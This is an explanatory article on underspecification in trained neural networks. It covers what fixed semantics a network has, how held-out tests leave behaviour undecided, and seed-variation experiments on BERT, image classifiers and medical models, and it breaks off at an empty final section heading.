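# Underspecification, training randomness and the meaning of a trained neural network

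## What a fixed meaning for a trained network would be

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by doing arithmetic with a long list of stored numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

Engineers build trained neural networks into larger systems, alongside controllers and other parts that have exact specifications. Some engineers want to prove statements about the whole system, for example that a vehicle brakes when the road ahead is blocked. Such a proof needs a fixed semantics for every part, meaning one definite mathematical object, such as a function, that the part stands for. The specification supplies this object for parts that people design, but training produces only a list of numbers, which depends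 partly on chance. It is therefore less obvious than it seems which object a trained network stands for, and whether there is only one.

### A network as a function of input and weights

A network with weights w takes an input x and produces an output f(x; w). The architecture, or plan of the arithmetic, determines f, and training determines w. *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (Jia, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a network as a function f: P × X → Y that takes a parameter and an input. Supervised learning, or learning from examples that include the right answer, is then the search for a good parameter.

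A toy network with two inputs and three weights computes f(x; w) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃). On the input (3, 1), the weights (1, −1, 0) and the weights (0, 1, 1) both give 2. On the input (1, 3), the first weights give 0 and the second give 4. Someone who saw only the outputs for (3, 1) could not tell the two networks apart. Practical networks stack many such units and have millions or billions of weights.

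The expression f(x; w) describes a family of functions of x, one for each setting of the weights w, and fixing w picks out one of them.

### Training and the held-out test

Training starts from a dataset S of n examples and a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is on a given example. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat the learning algorithm as a "randomized mapping" from datasets to weights. Given S, it returns weights w with probability P(w | S). The randomness comes from choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, which are all generated from a single number, the seed. Two runs on the same data with different seeds will usually end with different weights.

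The algorithm can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on S. Its users care about the population risk, the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that supplied S, but they cannot compute it directly because they do not know the distribution. A low empirical risk may only mean that the weights have fitted chance patterns in S, so engineers also measure the loss on held-out examples from the same distribution.

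How far can one trust the measurement? Since the weights do not depend on the held-out examples, a standard inequality applies, and Xu and Raginsky give the sample size that follows from it:

n = (2σ²/α²) · ln(2/β)

This many examples are enough to keep the gap between measured and true risk to at most α, except with probability β. The quantity σ bounds the spread of the loss. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, then σ is ½, and keeping the gap within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes about 18,450 examples. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the test works equally well for networks of any size.

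Held-out validation gives only a narrow assurance, though. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. If foggy scenes make up 1 percent of the data, a network that gets every foggy scene wrong and everything else right scores 99 percent, and so does one that gets every foggy scene right and makes the same number of mistakes on clear scenes. The contract does not cover inputs from a different distribution.

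### Stochastic maps

Some components can give different outputs for the same input, so a function is the wrong way to describe them. A stochastic map, usually called a Markov kernel, assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, says readers lose little by thinking of it as a "noisy map". Between finite sets, a stochastic map f is a table of nonnegative numbers f(y | x) in which the entries for each input x add up to 1.

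Suppose that a road is either blocked or clear. A camera network f reports one or the other, with some errors, and a controller g turns the report into an action, also with some errors:

| Component and its input | One output | The other output |
|---|---|---|
| Network, road blocked | reports "blocked": 0.90 | reports "clear": 0.10 |
| Network, road clear | reports "blocked": 0.20 | reports "clear": 0.80 |
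| Controller, report "blocked" | brakes: 0.95 | drives on: 0.05 |
| Controller, report "clear" | brakes: 0.10 | drives on: 0.90 |

To compose the two, one sums over everything that could happen in between:

(gf)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) · f(y | x)

On a blocked road the vehicle brakes with probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865. On a clear road it brakes with probability 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27. This calculation is matrix multiplication. The result is another stochastic map, from road to action, and it composes with further components in the same way. An ordinary function is the special case in which every matrix entry is 0 or 1. For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.

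A language model with completely fixed weights can still produce random output. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) describes one step of a language model as three maps in sequence. An embedding turns the text so far into vectors, a backbone turns the vectors into a single hidden state, and a head turns that state into a probability distribution over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding and the backbone are typically deterministic, and randomness enters only when the program draws the next token.

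Cornish (2024), in *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, treats the general case of a network f(x, U) whose output depends on an extra random quantity U. He combines f and U into one stochastic map, which sends each x to the distribution of f(x, U). If U is the random choice of weights, the result is the averaged map over all the networks that training might return.

### Boxes, wires, copying and discarding

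Engineers often draw systems as boxes joined by wires. A Markov category is a set of rules that gives such drawings an exact mathematical meaning when the components have random outputs. Fritz coined the name, but Golubtsov, and later Cho and Jacobs, had already worked with closely related definitions.

A wire stands for a kind of thing that can pass along it, such as road states, reports or actions. A box stands for a stochastic map. Joining the output of one box to the input of another composes their maps, as with the camera network and the controller. Boxes drawn side by side run independently. A box with no input wire is a probability distribution, such as the frequency of blocked roads.

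Wires can also split and end. Splitting a wire copies whatever passes along it, so the same report can go to the controller and to a logbook. Ending a wire discards its contents. If a designer doesn't need the logbook, discarding that wire leaves the distribution of everything else. Running a box and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. In the tables above, this law means that each row adds up to 1. Copying obeys no similar law, because copying the output of a noisy box differs from running the box twice on a copied input.

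Fritz compares working directly with measure theory, the usual foundation of probability, to programming in machine code. He derives theorems from his short list of rules, sometimes with a few added, and these theorems hold in every system that satisfies the rules used, including finite tables and Gaussian noise. One of his examples contains no probabilities, and its boxes record only which outputs are possible for each input. That version suits safety claims of the form "this output never occurs", because they don't depend on how likely the other outputs are.

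### Why a proof needs one meaning per box

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) separates a model's abstract structure, given by a diagram, from its semantics, which assigns a concrete object to each wire and box. Without a semantics, the diagram proves nothing about braking. A semantics based on neural networks assigns a dimension to each wire and a network to each box. The assignment respects how the boxes are joined, so the meaning of the whole can be calculated from the meanings of the parts, without examining the inside of each part again.

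The claim that the system brakes on a blocked road with probability at least 0.86 follows from the two tables alone. If an engineer replaces the camera network with one built quite differently, the proof is still valid provided that the new network has the same table. If the replacement reports a blocked road correctly only 60 percent of the time, the probability of braking falls to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.61 and the claim is false. The claim has no definite truth value as long as "the camera network" might refer to either of the two. A weaker premise is sometimes enough. For example, any network that reports a blocked road correctly with probability at least 0.90 gives a braking probability of at least 0.865. But somebody then has to prove that the network meets this condition, which is again a statement about a definite object.

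Practical verification of networks starts from the same requirement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines the problem for a trained network f that maps m real numbers to n real numbers as deciding whether the output f(x) has property Q for every input x with property P. This assumes that f is one function, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX, the field's standard file format, still has no formal semantics. They propose an interface that lists what a file format must supply before a question about a network has an exact meaning, including a rule that maps a model file to the precise mathematical function it computes.

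*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements a rule of this sort in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks. In this framework, the same network graph denotes a function over the exact real numbers and a function over the rounded 32-bit numbers that hardware uses. The two functions can differ, and the paper warns that people may then prove a property of one while the deployed system runs the other.

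### Three candidates for the meaning

Settling the file format and the arithmetic still leaves open which object "the trained network" refers to. There are three serious candidates.

| What the words refer to | Mathematical object | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen weight file | A function, or a stochastic map, from inputs to outputs | This network detects obstacles in fog |
| The training pipeline | A probability distribution over weights | A network from this pipeline detects them with probability p |
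| All networks that pass the tests | A set of functions or stochastic maps | Every network that passes detects them |

The function f takes two inputs, x and w. A frozen file holds w constant, which leaves a function from x to outputs that fits between a camera and a controller.

The training pipeline is everything used to produce the trained network except the seed: the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the settings and the validation. When the seed is drawn at random, the pipeline defines a probability distribution over the trained weights, w. This is Xu and Raginsky's P(w | S) for one particular dataset S.

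The networks that pass the tests form a set. D'Amour and colleagues narrow it to the near-optimal set, which contains the networks that the pipeline could return with about equally low error on the training distribution. A set doesn't include probabilities for its members, so someone must pick a member or choose a distribution over the members before anything can go on the w wire.

Whether a claim about "the trained network" is true can depend on whether the phrase refers to a particular file, the pipeline, or the set of passing networks. Suppose a pipeline returns network A for 70 percent of seeds and network B for the other 30 percent. Both pass the held-out test, but only A detects obstacles in fog. The claim "The trained network detects obstacles in fog" is then true of a file that holds A but not of one that holds B. If the phrase refers to the pipeline's output for a random seed, the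 claim is true with probability 0.7. If it refers to all the passing networks, the claim is false.

Whether the meaning is fixed depends on which of these objects the person asking has in mind. A manufacturer who ships a single file and never changes it needs to know whether that file determines the same function on every machine that runs it. A regulator who approves a pipeline that will produce a new file every month needs to know what the files have in common, and may learn very little about that from a held-out score.

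## Underspecification: what held-out tests leave undecided

Networks A and B in the fog example pass the same held-out test but compute different functions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors (functions from inputs to outputs) with about the same risk on the training distribution. The term describes the pipeline, not any one network it produces.

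### The near-optimal set

Write P for the training distribution, (X, Y) for an example from it and ℓ for the loss. The population risk of a predictor f is then

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

To write the near-optimal set exactly, one needs a tolerance ε above the lowest risk, R_min:

F* = { f the pipeline could return : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

D'Amour and colleagues say only that the risk should be "similar", so anyone who applies the definition has to choose ε. It makes little sense to choose a value smaller than the differences the test can reliably detect. On a test of 1,000 examples, networks with true error rates of 1.0 and 1.5 percent make about 10 and 15 mistakes, and the worse network will sometimes make fewer mistakes by chance.

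Validation is part of the pipeline, so it helps determine the near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues study pipelines that validate mainly on held-out data. A manufacturer who also rejects every network that fails a test in fog has a different pipeline, with a smaller near-optimal set.

An underspecified problem is like an equation with too many unknowns. Both (3, 7) and (9, 1) solve x + y = 10, and a program that searches for a solution can stop at either, depending on where it starts. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs the sum, but it does to someone who needs x − y, which is −4 for the first solution and 8 for the second. Similarly, having many networks in the near-optimal set causes trouble only if they differ on inputs that matter to the user. The set may well contain a network that handles fog correctly, but the manufacturer cannot use the held-out score to identify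 it.

Statisticians have a related notion, the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in some class whose loss is close to the best. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set can include models that no practical training procedure would find, so it is usually larger than F*. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller set, which contains only networks that differ in their random seed.

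Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same case, for example when one model approves a loan and another refuses it. This can happen even for ordinary applicants from the training distribution. Ley and colleagues point out that explanations can conflict too. A common kind of explanation measures how fast the output changes as each input changes, and two networks can give the same output for an applicant even when these rates are quite different.

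### Overfitting, structural failure and weight symmetries

A held-out test is designed to catch overfitting, which is the fitting of chance patterns in the training examples. Underspecification concerns networks that have all passed such a test. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by which loss has many minimisers. Many settings of the weights minimise the training loss, and much of the theory of deep learning is about whether the one that training finds also has a low test loss. The paper argues that for large language models many settings also minimise the test loss, and that theorists should ask what else is true of the one that training finds.

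Structural failure is a conflict between the test score and the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so a network that ignores the ink scores worse on the held-out test than one that uses it. But the network that uses the ink will fail in a clinic where it is given the image before any doctor has marked the lesion. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, the network that the user wants scores just as well as the others.

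The two problems therefore have different remedies. Fixing the lesion network requires changing the data or accepting a lower score. When a pipeline is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues suggest that adding requirements need not reduce held-out performance.

Weight symmetries are changes to a network's weights that leave its function the same. For example, one can reorder the ten units of a hidden layer in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output, provided each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. With units of the form max(0, ·), one can also double all the weights into a unit and halve all the weights out of it. D'Amour and colleagues sometimes illustrate underspecification with "different weight configurations", but a proof about a component's behaviour depends only on the function the component computes. A pipeline that returned only reordered copies of one network would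 therefore still have a definite meaning.

The choice between equivalent weight files may matter in one case, when the engineers plan to fine-tune the network after delivery. Reizinger and colleagues note that two sets of weights that compute the same function can respond differently to further training.

### How far agreement carries over to new inputs

Suppose that two networks f and g disagree with probability e on inputs from the training distribution P. How often can they disagree on inputs from a new distribution Q? Let D be the set of inputs on which they disagree, and suppose that no input is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. Then

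Q(D) = Σ_{x in D} Q(x) ≤ Σ_{x in D} M · P(x) = M · P(D) = M · e

For continuous inputs, the same argument works with densities and integrals. If e is 0.001 and M is 50, the networks disagree on at most 5 percent of the new inputs.

One cannot improve on this bound without knowing more about the networks. If foggy scenes make up 1 percent of the training distribution, a distribution of foggy scenes alone has M = 100. Networks that disagree on 0.1 percent of all scenes may therefore disagree on as many as 10 percent of the foggy ones, which happens if all their disagreements are on foggy scenes.

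Held-out scores usually don't limit e tightly enough for the bound to be useful. When two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so two networks with 99 percent accuracy disagree on at most 2 percent of inputs. Multiplying by 50 gives 100 percent, which rules nothing out. A better method is to measure the disagreement directly by running both networks on fresh inputs from P and comparing their outputs, which requires no labels. If about 3,000 inputs produce no disagreement, one can be 95 percent confident that e is below 0.001. But this result covers only the two networks compared, and a regulator who approves a pipeline also needs to know about networks that nobody has trained yet.

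If P gives no probability to some of the new inputs, no finite M exists. If a share q of Q falls in this uncovered region, the best available upper bound on the probability that the networks disagree is M · e + q, where M now refers only to the covered region. When all of Q lies in the uncovered region, q is 1, and the networks may disagree on every new input.

More data from the same source cannot fix this. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a version of the point for causal models, where the new inputs come from interventions, or deliberate changes to a system. They disclose that they used generative AI to help with proofs, but the core of this one is short enough to check by hand. Suppose two candidates, g and g′, both fit all the data but give different answers on a fraction δ of the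 new inputs. A learner must choose a predictor h. Wherever g and g′ differ, h differs from at least one of them. The rates at which h disagrees with g and with g′ therefore add up to at least δ, so the larger is at least δ/2. If the truth could be either g or g′, the learner's worst-case error is at least δ/2, however many examples it has seen.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also give an example with images of handwritten digits in coloured ink. Each image contains a pointer digit, a left digit and a right digit. A pointer below 5 selects the left digit, and a pointer of 5 or more selects the right one. The label records whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, digits of 5 and above are close to red and smaller digits are close to green, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour give every image the same label. Networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made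 no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited a single digit so that its colour might no longer match its shape, the networks' labels differed from the shape rule's on 26 percent of the edits, exactly as often as the colour rule's do. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, so that some training images distinguished the two rules, the error on edits fell to 3 percent as the dataset grew.

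This example also makes structural failure harder to diagnose. D'Amour and colleagues observe that if the problem were structural, identically trained predictors would share the same defect. In a related experiment by Khanzadeh and colleagues, all three networks trained from different seeds on fully colour-matched images relied on colour, although the shape rule would have scored just as well. A shared defect can therefore also come from an inductive bias, a tendency of the training procedure to consistently prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well.

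### An epidemic that early case counts cannot settle

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two unknown parameters. A population of N people consists of S susceptible, I infected and R recovered people. The transmission rate is β, and D now stands for the average number of days for which a person stays infectious:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

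dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I. The number of infected people therefore grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early counts, but we can learn almost nothing else about β and D from them.

The pairs β = 0.2, D = 10 days and β = 0.6, D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day (0.2 − 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.5). In a city of one million people with 10 initial infections, both pairs predict about 200 infected people after 30 days. The two predictions differ by roughly one person, which no real surveillance system could detect.

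To find the peak, write s = S/N and i = I/N, and let R₀ = βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R₀s)

The epidemic starts with s close to 1 and i close to 0, so integrating gives

i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R₀

Infections stop rising when βs = 1/D, which means s = 1/R₀. Substituting this value gives the peak:

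i_max = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

| β | D | Early growth per day | R₀ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 days | 0.1 | 2.0 | 15.3% |
| 0.6 | 2 days | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

In the city of one million, the first pair predicts about 153,000 people infected at once and the second about 15,000, so a health service would prepare very differently for the two.

D'Amour and colleagues generated data from this model and then fitted β and D to the early part of the curve by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps that reduce the error. The starting value of D determined which pair the search found, and the peaks of some of the resulting forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. The distribution from which they drew the starting values also affected the distribution of forecasts. If 70 percent of the runs predict a large epidemic, that figure partly reflects how the programmer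 chose the starting values, so it doesn't mean that a large epidemic is 70 percent likely.

The model in this experiment is correct, since it generated the data, but resolving the ambiguity takes another kind of observation. A count of recoveries would be enough, because the third equation gives D as I divided by dR/dt. D'Amour and colleagues say that epidemiologists in practice use outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus and surveys of how often people meet.

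D'Amour and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in real genetic data. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so researchers who predict a trait often group the variants into clusters and keep one from each. They predicted eye pressure from 129 clusters and built 1,000 linear models, each using a different selection of variants. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants. On 14,898 participants with a more distant genetic profile, the models' errors varied far more. The rank correlation between a model's errors in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British test would have been little help in choosing a good one for the other group.

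### Equal risk and unrelated errors

The epidemic model has two parameters, while networks often have more parameters than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network of this kind for which they can calculate the risk exactly in the limit of large size. It has one hidden layer:

f_W(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

The weights W into the hidden layer are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the outgoing weights θ. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function σ. The inputs are vectors of d numbers, spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d. The correct answer for an input x is the linear function β₀ᵀx, where β₀ is a vector of coefficients. If there are more hidden units than examples, many choices of θ fit every example perfectly. The training rule selects the smallest such θ, which gradient descent also reaches when it starts from zero. The random choice of W serves as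 the seed.

As the numbers of inputs, units and examples grow in fixed proportion, the risk approaches a value R that is the same for almost every W. A held-out test therefore cannot separate two such networks. To see how different they are, let h₁ and h₂ be their errors, meaning prediction minus correct answer. The average squared difference between the two predictions is

E[(h₁ − h₂)²] = E[h₁²] + E[h₂²] − 2E[h₁h₂] = 2R − 2E[h₁h₂]

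In networks with few units this quantity is small compared with R. As the number of units grows, it rises to nearly 2R and stays there over a wide range of sizes, so E[h₁h₂] must be close to zero. This means the errors are nearly orthogonal, and knowing one network's error on an input barely helps predict the other's. D'Amour and colleagues say in their main text that the prediction functions are nearly as orthogonal as they can be, but their appendix shows this for the errors. The predictions of two accurate networks have to resemble each other, because both resemble the correct answer.

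One can exploit the difference by adding a small fixed vector x₀ to every test input. On average, a network responds to such a shift as if it were linear, with some vector of coefficients a(W). The correct answer changes by β₀ · x₀, and the risk becomes approximately

R + [(β₀ − a(W)) · x₀]²

D'Amour and colleagues pick one network, with first-layer weights W₀, and choose x₀ to point along the part of a(W₀) that is orthogonal to β₀. The shift leaves the correct answers unchanged, because β₀ · x₀ = 0, but it moves every prediction of the chosen network and roughly triples its risk. An independently drawn network's leftover coefficients point in a mostly different direction, so its risk hardly changes.

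The shift is much shorter than a typical input, but the density-ratio bound gives no protection against it. The training inputs all lie on one sphere, and adding x₀ moves almost all of them off it, into a region with zero probability under P.

D'Amour and colleagues used the target network's weights to find x₀. A natural change, such as a new camera, would have the same effect only if it happened to line up with that direction, so their result doesn't show that small shifts usually have this effect. Their network also has an untrained first layer, unlike practical networks. The calculation proves that networks with equal risk can have separate weaknesses, but only experiments on practical networks can show how often ordinary changes expose them.

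### Close in distribution, different elsewhere

Because language models output probabilities, researchers compare them using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When p is the true distribution of the text and q is the model's, the divergence is the model's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. If the divergence is zero, no test on text from p can reveal a flaw in q.

Reizinger and colleagues show what this leaves open using a language whose sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Its sentences follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. A prompt that begins "aba" breaks the second rule and has probability zero, so the test loss doesn't depend on how a model completes it. The researchers trained a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and gave it prompts that break the second rule.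 It completed 43.7 percent of them so that the numbers still matched. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, which encouraged this behaviour in one model and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but how often they matched the numbers on these prompts differed widely.

The same problem arises when a prompt is rare but possible, and real text rarely rules out a prompt altogether. Suppose one kind of prompt has probability one in a million, and the right next token has probability 0.99 under p and 0.01 under q, with the remaining probability on the same other token in both cases. The models behave in opposite ways on that prompt, but it adds only about 0.0000045 to the divergence. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this type about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For a particular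 family of text distributions that supports this ability, they construct another distribution, as close as one likes in KL divergence, that lacks it on sufficiently long prompts. So a low loss does not imply the ability. The result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a model without it, and they suggest that inductive biases explain why trained models have it.

Two models can also give almost the same outputs from different internal vectors, usually called representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that turn an input into a vector f(x), compare it with a vector g(y) for each label or token y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If two such models have exactly the same output probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear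 map turns the representations of one into those of the other. Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee even an approximate version of this result. To show this, the paper constructs a second model by rearranging the first model's label vectors, along with the clusters of inputs near them, and then lengthens the label vectors in both. As each model becomes more certain of its top label, the divergence between the two falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a score for how well a linear map relates their representations, which is 1 for a perfect relation, never rises above 0.001.

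Their evidence from trained networks is weaker. Two image classifiers with similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, had a linear similarity of 0.55, and the clusters for some labels had swapped places. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they were not close in distribution. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that the problem may shrink with size.

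A follow-up paper offers a stronger test. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that representations are close to linearly related when two models have sufficiently similar logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. KL divergence controls the logits only if every probability is at least some τ > 0:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL

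With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is more than 20 million. The paper also describes experiments in which student networks were trained to imitate a teacher. On artificial data, students that matched the teacher's probabilities and students that matched its logits all reached 99.9 percent accuracy, but linear similarity to the teacher was 0.58 for those that matched probabilities and 0.999 for those that matched logits.

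How engineers connect a component determines whether a difference in representations makes its meaning ambiguous. If the rest of the system uses only the final output, the internal vectors are as irrelevant as the order of the hidden units. Some designs also send the hidden layer's output to a monitor that looks for signs of trouble. The component then has two outputs, and a held-out test of the labels checks only one of them. A monitor that works with one network may fail with its replacement, even if the two networks almost always give the same label.

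## Networks that score alike on test data and diverge elsewhere

Networks with equal held-out scores can behave very differently on new inputs, but the networks that practical pipelines produce might still behave alike. To find out, researchers train a network several times with different seeds and check that the held-out scores match. They then run a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that held-out data do not test. If every network fails, the cause is something the runs have in common. If some pass and others fail, the behaviour depends on random choices made during training.

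### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

The first experiments of this kind used artificial tasks. In 2018, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in strings. The networks consistently scored above 99 percent on held-out strings, but on one test outside the training distribution their accuracy ranged from nearly 0 to over 90 percent. Researchers deliberately leave certain kinds of example out of the training data for such tasks, so McCoy, Min and Linzen repeated the experiment with ordinary English in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019).

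McCoy and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it 100 times on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. For each pair, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began with the same BERT weights. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples.

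All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on 9,815 held-out sentence pairs. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs in which matching words are a misleading clue to whether one sentence implies the other. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. A network that answers "implied" whenever the words match gets every such pair wrong, while random guessing would get half right.

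| Why the first sentence does not imply the second | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Misread prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Misread relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Misread conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive read as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Someone who had fine-tuned BERT only once might have concluded that it doesn't distinguish subject from object at all, or that it usually does. But the networks were fairly consistent on five of HANS's six main categories. The table shows results from the sixth, and even in that category all 100 networks failed on passives.

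McCoy and colleagues suspected that the networks would vary even more if BERT's original training were also repeated. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained a larger version of BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times on MNLI. This again gave 100 networks with nearly equal held-out scores (83.4 to 84.4 percent). Their scores varied much more on HANS and a second set of stress tests. Networks that shared an original training run tended to resemble each other, which shows that random choices in that training can still affect a network after fine-tuning.

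The held-out score partly predicted accuracy on some stress tests. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about 0.4 on sentences with spelling errors, but only 0.07 on HANS. The stress tests also correlated weakly with one another, so a network that passes one may fail others. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes an individual trained network, and that comparing architectures or learning algorithms requires training with several seeds.

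### Photographs, eye scans and skin

D'Amour and colleagues ran similar experiments on image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, on ImageNet 30 times, always starting from the same weights, pretrained on a much larger collection. The BiT runs differed in their seeds and in the distribution used to initialize the weights added for fine-tuning.

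One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation or blur to the ImageNet test images. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy for each group of networks, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for corruptions at their strongest level.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
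| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test, but only about three times as much on images with changed brightness. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its accuracy on images with changed contrast varied more than ResNet-50's, so better average robustness did not make the result of a single training run more predictable. The researchers found no reliable correlation between a network's score on the standard test and its score on the corrupted images.

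D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the small differences on ObjectNet were just noise by comparing the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors fell at random among equally good networks. Random errors would produce a spread as large as the observed one with probability 0.002 for ResNet-50, and with a probability that rounds to zero for BiT. On the standard test, the probabilities were 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT. The differences on the standard test therefore looked like chance, while some networks really were better than others on ObjectNet. The standard score still partly predicted the ObjectNet score for BiT, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

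In one of the smaller medical experiments, the researchers fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. How well the networks ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for this difference gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, was also similar for two of the networks on the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A doctor who had learned to interpret one network's risk scores could therefore misread the other's.

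The evidence from skin conditions is weaker. Ten networks, again differing only in their initial weights at fine-tuning, varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance. Chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four types they report. For the fourth, Fitzpatrick type IV with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03. If the four tests were independent, at least one would give a value this low by chance about 11 percent of the time (1 − 0.97⁴). The researchers call these results exploratory.

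### Gender shortcuts and hospital records

A network can also reach the usual score by relying on a shortcut, a clue that works on the training distribution but that the user may not want it to use. D'Amour and colleagues looked for gender shortcuts by fine-tuning their five BERT models 20 times each on two tasks. The tasks were scoring how similar two sentences are and deciding which person a pronoun refers to.

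For the first task, each network scored how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. The correlation between the gap in these two scores and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks, although their held-out scores all lay between 0.87 and 0.90. On the pronoun task, a similar measure ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. A network's held-out score was a poor guide to how strongly it relied on gender (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so a developer could choose a network that relied less on gender while losing little or no accuracy.

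In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used hospital records from 703,782 patients to retrain a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the part that carries information forward through a patient's history, so part of the variation comes from the architecture. They were concerned that a network might learn hospital routine instead of physiology, because staff tend to order tests at particular times and order extra tests for patients they are worried about.

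The researchers shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks performed worse and differed more from one another than on the original test. In two networks that differed only in their seeds, the changes reversed many of each network's decisions about whether a patient was at risk. These reversals were mostly for different patients or at different times, so a hospital could not have used one network to find out which patients the other would misjudge.

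### Equal scores without equal outputs

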